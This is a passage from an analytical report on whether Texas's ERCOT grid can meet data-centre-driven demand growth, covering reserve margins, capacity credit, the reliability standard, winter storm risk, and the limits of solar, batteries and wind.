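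The 175,000 MW (175 GW) that Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, gave in July can't fill this gap. ERCOT hadn't classified any projects by then, so the figure can't be the result of the method that the PUCT chose. Producing the same total with that method would take about 50 GW of Base Load from new large loads, since ERCOT's base forecast for 2032 is about 111 GW and the medium-sized customers in the preliminary forecast appear to add about 13 GW.

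The table shows the 2032 peak for different shares of the audited 200 GW, assuming all Base Load reaches its full request by then. The last column applies the 49.8% from ERCOT's 2025 method to all of it, which is only approximate because some projects aren't data centres.

| Share of the 200 GW that becomes Base Load | Peak if ERCOT counts full requests (GW) | Peak if sites use 49.8% (GW) |
|---|---|---|
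| 25% | 175 | 150 |
| 50% | 225 | 175 |
| 100% | 325 | 224 |

Vegas's figure fits equally well with a quarter of the audited demand becoming Base Load and ERCOT counting it in full, or with half becoming Base Load and the sites using half of what they requested. The audit can show which share is closer, but not how much power the sites will use. If ERCOT counts full requests and most of the projects pass, its official forecast could again be far above what its chief executive expects.

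## Testing whether supply covers a forecast

Once planners have a demand forecast, they must check whether enough power plants will be running to meet it. In June 2026 the ERCOT grid had about 190,000 MW of power plants and batteries, according to Sierra Club figures. That is more than twice the record demand, yet ERCOT's latest five-year projection shows supply falling short from 2028. This is because the total counts each plant's rated capacity, which is the most it can produce in good conditions. Solar farms produce nothing after dark, wind can almost stop on a hot evening, batteries run out of charge, and gas plants break down.

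### Reserve margin and capacity credit

The usual measure of spare supply is the reserve margin:

Reserve margin = (counted supply − firm peak demand) ÷ firm peak demand

Firm demand excludes customers who have agreed to let ERCOT cut them off when power is short. With 115,000 MW of counted supply and 100,000 MW of firm demand, the margin is 15%. ERCOT (2025) explains that the forecast assumes normal weather, so the spare 15,000 MW has to cover hotter days, broken plants and new plants that open late.

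Counted supply is each plant's rated output multiplied by its capacity credit, the share of that output planners can rely on when a shortage is most likely. To estimate the credit of solar farms, an analyst first simulates the grid and adjusts demand until shortages occur at a chosen rate, such as once in ten years. The analyst then adds 1,000 MW of solar, which makes shortages rarer, and raises demand by a fixed number of megawatts in every hour to bring shortages back to the original rate. If that takes 400 MW of extra demand, the credit is 40%. Engineers call this effective load carrying capability.

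The credit falls as more of the same resource is added. Suppose demand is 90 GW at 6 pm and 80 GW at 9 pm, and solar farms produce 70% of their rating at 6 pm and nothing at 9 pm. The first 10 GW of solar cuts the most that other plants must supply from 90 GW to 83 GW, a credit of 70%. The next 10 GW cuts the 6 pm figure to 76 GW, but other plants must still supply 80 GW at 9 pm, so their peak falls by only 3 GW, a credit of 30%. A third 10 GW doesn't lower the peak at all. A planner who kept using 70% would count 21 GW for solar farms that replace only 10 GW of other plants.

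Batteries lose credit for a different reason, which is that the first ones added eliminate the short shortages and leave the longer ones. A 1,000 MW battery that can run for two hours at full power can supply 1,000 MW throughout a two-hour shortage, but only 500 MW throughout a four-hour one.

A credit depends on everything else on the grid, so one measured on today's fleet may be wrong for 2030. ERCOT and the consultancy PowerGem therefore planned to simulate each of the CDR's five future fleets separately, according to ERCOT's *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) February 2025 Update to WMS* (2026).

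### The same plants in the afternoon and the evening

The next table compares the mid-2026 fleet with ERCOT's demand forecasts for two hours of summer 2026, as reported in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026). The hours are in standard time. The credits are round numbers chosen for illustration, not ERCOT's own.

| Resource | Rated output (MW) | Credit at 5 pm | Counted at 5 pm (MW) | Credit at 9 pm | Counted at 9 pm (MW) |
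|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, coal and nuclear | 89,673 | 85% | 76,222 | 85% | 76,222 |
| Solar | 39,591 | 60% | 23,755 | 0% | 0 |
| Wind | 40,739 | 15% | 6,111 | 15% | 6,111 |
| Batteries | 20,438 | 20% | 4,088 | 50% | 10,219 |
| Total supply | 190,441 | – | 110,176 | – | 92,552 |
| Forecast demand | – | – | 94,159 | – | 81,411 |
| Reserve margin | – | – | 17.0% | – | 13.7% |

Comparing rated output with afternoon demand would have given a margin of 102%. The margin is smaller in the evening than in the afternoon, even though evening demand is almost 13 GW lower. Doubling the solar fleet at the same credit would raise the afternoon margin to 42% and leave the evening margin unchanged. Without the extra solar, another 5,000 MW of data centres running constantly would cut the afternoon margin to 11% and the evening margin to 7%.

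The 85% credit allows for about 13,500 MW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity to be out of service. In summer 2025, such outages ranged from 8,472 MW to 19,699 MW, according to Texas RE. The evening margin falls to 6% at the top of that range.

Counting the same gas, coal and nuclear plants in full would raise the evening margin to 30%, so readers need to know how supply was counted to interpret a margin. ERCOT does not subtract plant outages from supply, because its margin is meant to cover them. This example subtracts them first, so its results are not comparable with ERCOT's targets.

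### The Texas reliability standard

A reserve margin describes one hour with normal weather. After Winter Storm Uri, the legislature told the PUCT to set requirements for reliability in every season, and in September 2024 the commission adopted a standard with three tests. ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026) explains that North American grid operators have traditionally relied on the average number of shortages. That average counts one hour without power the same as three days.

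The table applies the limits in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* to a study of 10,000 simulated years.

| Test | Limit | Most that 10,000 simulated years may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | On average, one shortage in ten years | 1,000 shortages |
| Duration | Under 12 hours, with a 1% tolerance | 100 years with a shortage of 12 hours or more |
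| Size | Less than utilities can safely rotate, with a 1% tolerance | 100 years with a shortage at or above that size |

Utilities rotate outages by cutting off one group of neighbourhoods for a short time, then the next. They can't cut circuits that serve hospitals and other critical customers. If the shortage is too large, they run out of circuits to rotate, and the same homes stay without power. ERCOT (2026), a summary of public comments, gives ERCOT's proposed limit as 13,988 MW for the 2026 study, rising to 14,509 MW for 2029.

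The simulation starts with the weather of a past year, which determines hourly demand and the output of wind and solar farms. It then adds random plant failures, which are more frequent in very cold weather, and runs the remaining plants and batteries hour by hour. It records a shortage whenever supply can't cover firm demand plus the minimum reserve that operators must keep. Running 250 sets of failures for each of 40 weather years produces 10,000 simulated years.

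Suppose two grids each have 1,000 shortages in those 10,000 years. Every shortage on the first grid lasts two hours, while 200 of those on the second last two days, each in a different simulated year. Both grids pass the frequency test, but the second fails the duration test because it has a two-day shortage in 2% of years.

With 40 equally weighted weather years, each makes up 2.5% of the simulations. One severe winter can therefore make the grid fail the test if it causes long shortages in more than 40% of its runs, or 1% of all runs. ERCOT proposed giving recent years more weight, which lowered the average number of shortages in its trial because the freezes of 1983 and 1989 counted for less. Nine of the eleven commenters who answered opposed the method, and some asked for an analysis grounded in meteorology. They had a good case, because the choice of weights could decide whether Texas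 passes.

If the grid fails the standard, ERCOT must propose changes to the market and estimate their cost, but no one is forced to build a plant. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, and the PUCT decides whether to act. In making that decision, the PUCT values each megawatt-hour of lost supply at $35,000, so cutting off 10,000 MW for ten hours would count as a $3.5 billion loss.

### Why the target margin rose

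For years ERCOT compared its reserve margin with a target of 13.75%. In July 2026, Hanson and colleagues reported that ERCOT had given NERC provisional targets of 22% for summer and 20% for winter, derived from trial simulations of the 2026 grid. In those trials, PowerGem estimated that the grid needed another 15 GW of "perfect capacity" (hypothetical plants that never fail) to pass all three tests.

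For the CDR's 2026 demand of 94,159 MW, the old target requires about 107,100 MW of counted supply and the new one about 114,900 MW, or 7,800 MW more for the same demand.

The 15 GW estimate doesn't fit the 22% target well. The December 2025 CDR gave an 18.3% margin for summer 2026, and adding 15 GW to its supply would raise that to about 34%. The simulations may have counted plants differently, or ERCOT may have changed the simulations before July. Either way, 22% is too provisional to treat as a precise threshold for a safe grid.

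There was no sign of a 15 GW gap during the summer itself. In its outlook for July, ERCOT put the chance of an energy emergency below 1% even in the riskiest evening hour, and the record demand later that month caused no emergency. Gas plants supplied 48% of the power at the peak, DiGangi reported, or about 44 GW from a fleet of almost 70 GW. But one good summer is weak evidence that the grid meets a standard that also covers rare winter storms.

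A percentage target is also awkward when most new demand comes from data centres. At 22%, the 175,000 MW peak that Vegas expects in 2032 would need 213,500 MW of counted supply, about 102,000 MW more than the CDR counted for 2026. The preliminary forecast would need almost 449,000 MW. Part of any margin covers extra air conditioning on very hot days, and data centres' demand varies much less with the weather than homes' does, so 22% may be too much for them. But they also add demand on winter mornings and late evenings, when supply is weakest. ERCOT has said the target could vary by year in future CDRs, which makes more sense than one fixed number.

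### The December 2025 CDR

The most recent CDR used the discounted 2025 load forecast, and even so the margin turned negative in 2028.

| Summer | Demand at 5 pm (MW) | Demand at 9 pm (MW) | New large loads with contracts (MW) | New large loads with only officer letters (MW) | Margin at 5 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94,159 | 81,411 | 4,894 | 2,733 | 18.3% |
| 2027 | 103,725 | 91,088 | 8,654 | 7,420 | Lower, still positive |
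| 2028 | 120,875 | 108,314 | 15,336 | 16,792 | Negative |
| 2029 | 127,905 | 115,532 | 17,130 | 21,233 | Negative |
| 2030 | 138,010 | 126,198 | 19,560 | 28,223 | Negative |

The 18.3% margin in 2026 implies roughly 111,400 MW of counted supply. The 2028 margin is negative, so supply that year must be below demand of about 120,900 MW. Supply therefore grows by less than 9,500 MW over the two years, while demand grows by 26,700 MW, nearly all of it from new large loads.

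Including the demand backed only by officer letters turns a surplus into a shortfall in 2028. Without that 16,792 MW, demand would be about 104,100 MW, and the supply counted for 2026 would cover it with a margin of 7%, even if no more plants opened.

The CDR is stricter about supply than about demand. It counts a planned plant only if the developer has signed a connection agreement, told the utility to start building the connection and put up enough money to pay for it. Gas plants also need their air permits. Developers had asked to connect more than 300 GW of new generation, but most of it was at too early a stage to count, according to Texas RE's *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report*. Caution about unbuilt plants is sensible, but applying it while counting demand from customers who haven't signed agreements makes later years look worse than they probably will be. Ten commenters asked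 ERCOT to add plants to the 2029 fleet for this reason. One suggested the opposite, assuming a one-year delay for planned projects.

ERCOT also ran one set of scenarios in which it could curtail large loads in an emergency under Senate Bill 6, and another that added gas plants that might receive loans from the Texas Energy Fund, a state programme. ERCOT had decided to add the curtailment scenario that autumn, according to its *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) October 2025 Update to WMS* (2025).

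A negative margin means that the demand forecast and the count of plants can't both come true. If planners expect 120 GW of demand and 115 GW of supply, then unless more plants open, customers with at least 5 GW of demand will have to wait, bring their own power or accept cuts when supply is short. ERCOT calls the CDR a snapshot and says it doesn't measure the risk of shortages in real-time operation. Blackouts become a serious possibility only if ERCOT connects the customers anyway and has no way to reduce their demand.

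The CDR's changing figures for summer 2026 are a good reason not to read it as a prediction. In May 2024 it showed margins of 55% to 64% for 2026 through 2029, with a warning that potential new loads could make them negative by 2029, S&P Global reported. Nine months later, its worst scenario had supply falling 6.2% short of peak demand in summer 2026 and 32.4% short by 2029, according to CBS News' *Texas' power grid could fall short of demand by 2026, ERCOT says*. By December 2025 the main margin figure for 2026 was 18.3%. Most of the swing came from changes in which future customers ERCOT counted and how much credit it gave each plant, rather than from plants closing and opening.

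The February 2025 report was more useful about timing because it showed that the net-peak margin could turn negative a year before the afternoon margin, as Sampson noted in *ERCOT Releases Texas Long-Term Capacity Demand and Reserve Plan*. The worked example above has the same weakness in the evening.

### Which demand figure each study uses

Several studies test whether Texas will have enough supply, but they don't start from the same demand.

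| Study | Demand figure |
|---|---|
| December 2025 CDR | ERCOT's discounted 2025 forecast |
| NERC long-term assessment, 2025 | Forecasts submitted in the first half of 2025 |
| NERC summer assessment, 2026 | A typical ERCOT peak of 83,224 MW |
| NERC long-term assessment, 2026 | Placeholder in the first submission; ERCOT planned to replace it with the Batch Zero forecast in September |
| Texas reliability assessment, 2026 | Planned: the Batch Zero forecast, with high and low cases for Studied Load |
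| December 2026 CDR | Planned: the same scenarios as the reliability assessment |

The last three studies all depend on the Batch Zero forecast, which the audit delayed. When ERCOT asked to skip the May CDR, it said the next would follow in December "on its regular schedule" (*Generation Capacity Information in Lieu of May 2026 Report*, 2026). If Base Load is still unverified by then, that report would have to use another provisional figure.

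The demand figure for the reliability assessment has been a problem from the start. The assessment covers 2026 and 2029, and ERCOT first intended to use the discounted 2025 forecast. In early March 2026, 14 commenters supported switching to a newer forecast built from the utilities' latest reports, even if that delayed the work. They did so before they could see the preliminary forecast that those reports produced, which hardly anyone considered usable.

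The placeholder in the first 2026 submission to NERC may count some sites twice. If a site on the 2025 list of new large loads has since opened, it is counted again in the 2026 base forecast, unless ERCOT removed it from the list. Verified Base Load wasn't ready in September, so NERC's 2026 long-term assessment may still use the placeholder or another stopgap.

For its 2025 long-term assessment, NERC simulated 2027 and 2029. It found that the near-term outlook for ERCOT had improved since the year before, but large loads would raise the risk later in the decade. The risky hours spread into more of the day, and Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* puts the greatest summer risk at 9 pm. In NERC's simulations, shortages also begin to appear in spring and autumn. Operators usually schedule repairs in these mild months, so constant demand from data centres could make it harder to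 find a safe week to shut a plant down.

For summer 2026, NERC expected every region to have enough supply for normal peak demand, according to Energy Central's *Executive Summary — NERC 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*. NERC named three areas at elevated risk in extreme conditions, and Texas wasn't one of them. That judgement proved correct, although actual demand was 9.5% above the typical forecast. A supply study can reach the right conclusion from an inaccurate demand forecast if the grid has enough spare supply, but that spare supply is shrinking, according to ERCOT's figures.

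### Winter, when plants fail together

Winter demand in Texas peaks at around 8 am, when there is little or no sunlight, and can stay high after dark. ERCOT's riskiest winter hours are from 6 to 9 in the morning and in the evening (ERCOT, 2026). Many Texas homes have electric heating, so demand climbs steeply as temperatures fall. On 20 February 2025, demand reached 80,376 MW, about 2,500 MW above ERCOT's typical estimate for that winter and 10,800 MW below its extreme one. The extreme estimate was 17% above the typical one, while the one-in-ten forecast for the following summer was only 7% above the typical forecast.

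Outages took out more than 30% of the Texas grid during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, although the state had appeared to have plenty of supply. The winter reserve margin before the storm was 17.5%, above the 13.75% target, according to a study by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported in Texas Scorecard's *ERCOT faces higher winter storm power outage risk than in 2021*.

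The failures had a common cause, extreme cold, which froze equipment at power plants of every type. The cold also froze gas wells and processing plants, which left some undamaged power plants without fuel. When utilities cut off electricity to save the grid, they also cut power to some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. At the worst point ERCOT ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, and the outages lasted almost three days. Under today's standard, a simulated year with such a storm would exceed both the 13,988 MW size limit and the 12-hour limit.

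A model that treats plant failures as independent almost never produces an event like this. Take 50 gas plants, each with a 10% chance of being out of service. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 15 are out at once is less than one in 50,000. If one freeze can disable them all, the risk depends mainly on how often such freezes occur. ERCOT's model therefore needs separate assumptions about cold weather and fuel. One commenter asked for tests of fuel shortages that affect many plants at once, while another worried that ERCOT might count some outages twice, once as ordinary breakdowns and once as weather damage.

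The result also depends on how well winter preparation is assumed to work. Texas now requires plants to protect their equipment against the cold, and earlier studies assumed that this prevents 85% of weather-related outages. ERCOT proposed a lower figure for extreme temperatures. If a severe freeze would disable 30,000 MW of unprotected plants, 4,500 MW would still fail at 85% effectiveness, and 12,000 MW would fail at 60%. That 7,500 MW difference is almost as large as the effect of raising the summer target from 13.75% to 22%.

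Seven of twelve commenters opposed the change, and several cited the grid's good performance in a recent winter storm, apparently Fern in January 2026. ERCOT got through Fern with one local transmission emergency and no rotating outages. This is encouraging, but demand peaked at only 75,572 MW, well below the previous winter's record, so Fern is weak evidence of how plants would perform in another storm like Uri. ERCOT's more cautious assumption therefore seems wiser.

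Official estimates of winter risk have fallen. For January 2026, ERCOT put the chance of having to declare an emergency at 1.4%, compared with 8.51% in the riskiest hour a year earlier. Generating capacity had grown by more than 11,000 MW since the previous winter, according to ERCOT (2025). Batteries can help with a short morning peak, but in a freeze that lasts for days they need spare power from other plants to recharge.

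ERCOT's *MORA February 2026* (2025), a monthly outlook, gave a margin of 52.8% for the riskiest hour in typical conditions. Demand in that case is 75,805 MW, so available supply is about 115,800 MW. If demand reached the previous winter's extreme estimate of 91,210 MW, the margin would drop to 27%. If the grid then lost 30% of that supply, a rough stand-in for Uri, it would be about 10,100 MW short. Utilities could manage a shortage of that size with rotating outages. With another 5,000 MW of data centres running through the storm, the shortage would be about 15,100 MW, more than utilities could safely rotate.

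## What solar, batteries and wind can supply

On 22 July 2026 the ERCOT grid met its record demand of 91,308 MW with more than 20,000 MW to spare, Cobler reported. ERCOT didn't ask Texans to save electricity, something it had done repeatedly in the summer of 2023. Since that summer, developers had added almost half of the state's solar capacity and about three quarters of its battery capacity.

The 20,000 MW figure is for the late afternoon, when solar farms were still producing a lot of power, so it is a poor guide to how many data centres the grid can serve around the clock.

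### The record day, hour by hour

Demand passed the previous day's record soon after noon, according to Grid Status. Solar output reached 33,634 MW that day and was still 28,712 MW at the 6 pm peak, according to IEEFA's *By the Numbers* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026). Solar had supplied only about 10,000 MW at the 2023 peak, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). Power was so plentiful at 6 pm that batteries were, on net, still charging.

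Over the next two hours solar output fell and the batteries began to discharge. By 8 pm they were supplying 11,400 MW, more than any other source except gas. Their highest output that day was 11,980 MW, then a record. Wamsted and Feaster say this record came at the demand peak, but if the batteries were charging at 6 pm, it must have come later in the evening.

At 9 pm batteries still met 11.9% of demand. They then started to run low, and at about 10 pm the wholesale price rose to $378 per MWh, the highest of the day. This price was far below the $5,000 cap, but it shows that the hour around 10 pm was the hardest to supply.

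Solar output reached about 34,700 MW on 27 July, just above the record of 34,665 MW set on 21 July, and battery discharge reached a new record of 13,255 MW on 23 August.

Texas had about 21 GW of batteries in the summer of 2026, and on most days they held about 25 GWh, according to Modo Energy's *ERCOT: breaking down Real-Time price spikes on August 23 and 26*. That would last a little over one hour at full power, or two hours at the 12 GW they supplied on 22 July.

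The August battery record came on one of the most difficult evenings of the summer. Battery output peaked at 7:50 pm, but the price did not peak until 9 pm, when it reached $561. An average of 10.8 GW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity was out of service that evening, and at 8 pm wind output was 42% below the forecast made a day earlier.

Three days later the batteries started the evening with less energy than usual. Their owners had sold 9.9 GWh before noon, about four times the normal amount, because full power lines in South Texas had pushed up morning prices there. Midday power then cost about twice as much as usual, so many owners did not recharge. Prices peaked at $781 at 10:15 pm. Battery owners respond to prices, so planners can't assume every battery will be full at sunset.

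### Capacity, pace and the queue

The table gives capacity in gigawatts. The figures for installed capacity come from Wamsted and Feaster for 2023, S&P Global for solar and batteries in 2025 and 2026, and Sierra Club for wind. ERCOT (2026) gives the queue of proposed plants in its July operations overview, and Sierra Club lists the projects with signed connection agreements.

| | Solar | Batteries | Wind |
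|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2023 | 22.2 | 5.1 | – |
| Installed at the end of 2025 | 37.4 | 16.7 | – |
| Installed in mid-2026 | 39.8 | 21.2 | 40.7 |
| Average added per year, 2024–2025 | 7.6 | 5.8 | – |
| Added in the first half of 2026 | 2.4 | 4.5 | – |
| In the queue, July 2026 | 158.0 | 165.7 | 48.8 |
| Signed agreement, due by 2030 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 8.3 |
| Signed projects as a share of the queue | 17% | 13% | 17% |

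The averages are based on the assumption that the 2023 figures are for the end of the year. Jankowski, in *Texas power grid has improved via solar*, gives a larger combined increase for solar and batteries since 2023, 40 GW, probably because that count starts earlier in that year.

Wind has grown much more slowly than batteries and solar. ERCOT counted about 11 GW of new capacity in 2025, including more than 5.2 GW of batteries and 4.5 GW of solar, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s market is transitioning toward storage and solar*. That leaves at most about 1.3 GW for wind, gas and everything else.

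Battery building has sped up. Installed capacity rose from 15.0 GW in September 2025 (IEEFA) to 21.6 GW the following July. Solar has fallen behind its developers' plans. Nationally, developers planned 43.4 GW of new solar and 24 GW of storage for 2026, with 40% of the solar and 53% of the storage in Texas, according to Energy Central's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That would add about 17 GW of solar and 13 GW of batteries in Texas in one year. By the end of June, ERCOT had gained 14% of that solar and 35% of those batteries. Some projects may open late in the year, but to meet the plan, solar would need to grow about six times as fast in the second half as in the first.

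The queue of proposed power plants totalled 457 GW in July, almost as much as the 474 GW of large loads waiting to connect in August. These totals don't show whether supply would meet demand, because many projects on both lists will never open and most of the proposed plants are solar farms and batteries.

Signed agreements are the closest guide to how much of ERCOT's queue will be built, because the queue totals don't show how many past requests became power plants. The agreements suggest that about one sixth of the queued solar and wind and one eighth of the batteries have a firm prospect of opening by 2030. More developers will sign before then, but some who have signed will be late or give up. Solar projects totalling 18.4 GW had signed agreements and were due to open by October 2027, about a year and a half after Sierra Club's count. At the average pace of 2024 and 2025, Texas would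 build only about 11 GW of solar in that time.

### Supplying 1 GW for 24 hours

Suppose a data centre uses a constant 1 GW, or 24 GWh a day, and its owner wants to supply it with only solar panels and batteries. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the panels power it directly for ten hours a day and the batteries power it for the other fourteen.

The batteries must then deliver 14 GWh each night. They lose some energy as heat when they charge and discharge, so if they return 85% of what they take in, they need 14 ÷ 0.85 = 16.5 GWh of charging. With the 10 GWh that goes straight to the data centre, the panels have to produce 26.5 GWh a day.

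A solar farm's capacity factor is its average output divided by its rated output. At 25%, a round figure for a good Texas site, 1 GW of panels produces 6 GWh a day (1 GW × 24 hours × 0.25). The data centre therefore needs 26.5 ÷ 6 = 4.4 GW of solar panels.

The actual fleet may have a lower capacity factor. Texas solar farms generated 45 TWh in the first nine months of 2025, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand with solar, wind, and batteries* (2025), which uses federal data. If operating capacity averaged about 33 GW, the capacity factor was 21%, and the data centre would need 5.3 GW of panels. However, the federal data may be too low, since ERCOT's own figures show solar passing coal in 2025, a year earlier than the federal forecast, according to E&E News' *Texas grid operator says it hit EIA’s solar milestone last year* (2026).

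A four-hour battery rated at 100 MW delivers 400 MWh when full, so the site needs 35 of them to deliver 14,000 MWh (14 GWh) each night. Together they could discharge at 3.5 GW. The data centre never uses more than 1 GW, but it needs this many batteries to store enough energy. The 14 GWh is more than half of what all the batteries in Texas typically held in the summer of 2026.

### Several cloudy winter days

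Winter sunshine can be strong. Solar output peaked at 29,735 MW in January 2026, according to ERCOT (2026), only 8% below the 32,298 MW that ERCOT (2026) reported for April. But short days and long spells of cloud limit how much electricity solar can supply in winter.

Suppose the batteries are full at sunset, and the next three days are overcast, cutting the panels' capacity factor from 25% to 8%. The 4.4 GW of panels then produces about 8.5 GWh a day, roughly a third of what the site needs. The panels can't meet the site's full demand again until the morning after the third day, 86 hours after that sunset. Over those hours, the data centre uses 86 GWh and the panels produce about 25 GWh.

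Supplying the other 61 GWh or so would take 152 batteries instead of 35. The extra 117 would be almost unused for most of the year. They would also be hard to recharge, because 4.4 GW of panels produces only enough for an ordinary day. Another 1 GW of panels would take about nine sunny days to recharge them.

The owner could keep the 35 batteries and build more solar instead. The site would need 13.8 GW of panels to produce 26.5 GWh on an overcast day. On a normal day, the panels would produce about three times what the data centre could use or store, and the owner would have to sell the surplus at midday, when other solar farms are also selling.

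| Supply for a constant 1 GW | Solar (GW) | Wind (GW) | 100 MW four-hour batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 4.4 | 0 | 35 |
| Three overcast days, with more batteries | 4.4 | 0 | 152 |
| Three overcast days, with more solar | 13.8 | 0 | 35 |
| Ordinary days, with wind | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |

Either way, covering those three days requires more than three times as much of the most expensive equipment. Few owners would pay for that if they could buy power from the grid or run a generator for a few days a year.

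The example is much harsher than real planning, because a grid can draw on solar farms hundreds of miles apart, and clouds rarely cover all of them at once. However, a large winter storm can cover most of Texas.

### What wind adds, and when it fails

Wind farms produce power at night, so they replace batteries as well as solar panels. Texas wind farms generated 87 TWh in the first nine months of 2025, a capacity factor of about 33% if about 40 GW was running.

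The last row of the table adds 2 GW of wind to the example, which is assumed to run at 38% of its rating at night and 25% by day. The wind supplies 0.76 GW through the night, or 10.6 GWh, and leaves 3.4 GWh to the batteries. By day it supplies half of the load. The data centre then needs a third as much solar and a quarter as many batteries as it did without wind.

The 38% figure for wind comes from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) for October, which gives typical output at 8 pm on the month's highest-demand day. The forecast is 15,477 MW from wind farms rated at 40,405 MW and nothing from solar farms rated at 40,226 MW. In one case out of twenty, wind output would be below 3,763 MW, about 9% of the farms' rated capacity.

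If wind stayed at 9% all night, the 2 GW of wind farms would supply less than 0.2 GW, and the nine batteries would be empty after about four and a half hours. A data centre that lost its supply at 10:30 pm would not get it back until morning. In the early afternoon of 26 August, wind output across ERCOT fell to 1.2 GW, about 3% of capacity.

The whole grid is also vulnerable to low wind in the evening. In ERCOT's typical case for 8 pm in October, the grid has reserves of 8,358 MW. If wind output drops to 3,763 MW and nothing else changes, the grid loses 11,714 MW of supply and is about 3.4 GW short. Emergency measures would cover 2.4 GW of that. Batteries might make up the rest, since ERCOT assumed they would supply 9,714 MW and they had discharged much more than that in August. ERCOT puts the chance of an emergency in that hour at 4% and names changes in wind output as the main risk. Planned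 autumn maintenance adds to the risk.

Wind and solar complement each other on most days, and the combination in the table is much cheaper than solar and batteries alone. But building more wind farms does little to protect against a calm evening, because calm weather often affects much of the state at once. ERCOT accounts for this when it sets capacity credit.

### Federal deadlines and foreign suppliers

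Federal tax credits have paid for a large part of new wind and solar farms. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 ends them for projects that start late. The Tax Adviser's *Navigating safe harbor rules for solar and wind Sec. 48E facilities* gives the dates:

| Construction of a wind or solar farm started | Latest date to be in service |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | End of 2029 |
| From 1 January to 4 July 2026 | End of 2030 |
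| After 4 July 2026 | End of 2027 |

Projects that start after 4 July 2026 have the earliest deadline, which few of them can meet, so developers rushed to begin work before then, which lawyers call safe-harbouring a project. *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, more than 200 GW of large American solar projects started in time. The firm expects the country to add about 40 GW of solar a year until 2030. If Texas built 40% of that, its share of the country's 2026 plans, it would add about 16 GW a year, about twice its pace in 2024 and 2025.

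Wind is in a weaker position than solar. Latitude Media's *Most solar and wind projects are safe harbored*, which appeared before the final rush, found that only 16% of wind projects due in 2029 or later had secured the credit, compared with 38% of solar projects. The Trump administration has also delayed the military permits that wind farms need, according to the Sierra Club.

The credits will mostly be gone by the time ERCOT's chief executive expects demand to approach 175,000 MW, and a solar farm that opens in 2031 or 2032 will probably get none. The consultancy Camelot Energy Group estimated that a 200 MW solar farm needs a contract price of $40 to $45 per MWh with the credit and in the mid-to-high $60s without it, Utility Dive reported. The 1 GW data centre in the example would buy about 9,700 GWh a year from its panels, so it would pay roughly $200 million more a year without the credit.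 Many developers could probably afford that, given that a delay may cost them up to $300 million per gigawatt. A company that supplies households would find it harder to pass the extra cost on to its customers.

Batteries and other projects besides wind and solar can still qualify for tax credits if they start by the end of 2033, according to projectfinance.law's *The One Big Beautiful Bill's Energy Tax Credit Timeline*. But to qualify, storage projects that start in 2026 must generally have at least 55% of their direct costs go to companies outside the control of China and a few other countries, compared with 40% for power plants, according to JD Supra's *IRS Issues New Guidance on Foreign Entity Restrictions*.

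The IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, published interim rules for this calculation in February. Developers still lacked guidance on when a foreign company counts as controlling a supplier, and Marshall reported that some large banks were reluctant to lend without it. Most large solar projects are exempt from the foreign-supplier rules because they started before 2026. Future battery projects won't be, so the rules may slow batteries more than solar over the next few years, even though the law's terms for batteries are more generous.

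Tariffs and permits could cause further delays. Tariff cases pending in July 2026 could raise the price of imported solar equipment or help American factories that compete with it. Wood Mackenzie estimated that 30% of the country's planned solar capacity could face longer federal reviews. Projects on private land can face these reviews too, because many need a federal permit.

### Opposition, curtailment and low prices

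In 2025, Texas Republicans proposed bills to require new permits for wind and solar farms, make their owners pay for backup power and favour gas plants over batteries, but the bills failed in the Texas House. Jankowski reports that Democrats have since won control of the House, which makes similar bills less likely to pass in the session that starts in January 2027. Critics object to federal subsidies, Chinese parts and dependence on the weather. Supporters say that solar farms and batteries are quick to build and lower wholesale prices.

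A Texas law from 2023 could also change which projects developers choose. From December 2027, ERCOT has to run a programme that pays new plants for being available in chosen hours and charges those that fall short. The programme applies to plants whose developers sign connection agreements from 2027 on. ERCOT was still asking how to treat solar farms with batteries. If it assesses the two together, the programme will encourage developers to add batteries, but if it assesses the solar farm alone, the programme could add a cost that batteries on the same site can't reduce.

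Grid operators sometimes order completed wind and solar farms to produce less because the lines that carry their output are full. This is called curtailment. It mostly affects West and South Texas, and ERCOT already allows for it on the coast in its monthly outlook. Farms also cut their own output when the price is too low to make selling worthwhile.

Batteries reduce this waste by charging at midday. They charged at a record 10.5 GW on the morning of 4 July 2026, according to Energy GPS's *Record-Breaking Holiday Week* (2026). But each new battery raises midday prices a little and lowers evening ones, which makes the next battery less profitable. The Dallas Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, warned that this could slow construction of batteries and other plants that can run on demand.

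If a battery returns 85% of the energy it stores, an owner who charges it at $22 per MWh, the usual midday price in late August 2026, has to sell at $26 to cover the cost of charging. Owners make most of their money on evenings when prices are far higher, and such evenings are now rarer. The peak price in the day-ahead market, where most power is sold, was above $125 per MWh on 75 days from June to September 2023, but on only five days in the same months of 2026. If large data centres opened faster than power plants, prices would recover and the slowdown could correct itself, but only after an expensive year or two.

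### How much growth they can carry

The best evidence for relying on solar, wind and batteries is that they have recently met almost all of the growth in the state's energy use. Wamsted and Feaster report that demand rose by 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026, and that the share of generation from wind and solar rose by three percentage points to 40.3%. If total generation grew as fast as demand, from 100 units to 105.4, then wind and solar grew from 37.3 units to 42.5 and supplied 5.2 of the 5.4 extra units, or about 96%.

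This argument is based on total energy over nine months and assumes that other plants can fill the gaps. They could in 2026, when gas supplied about 55% of generation around the net peak on 22 July, according to Grid Status. The record peak had also grown by only about 2 GW a year since 2023, so new solar farms and batteries didn't have to meet much new demand overnight.

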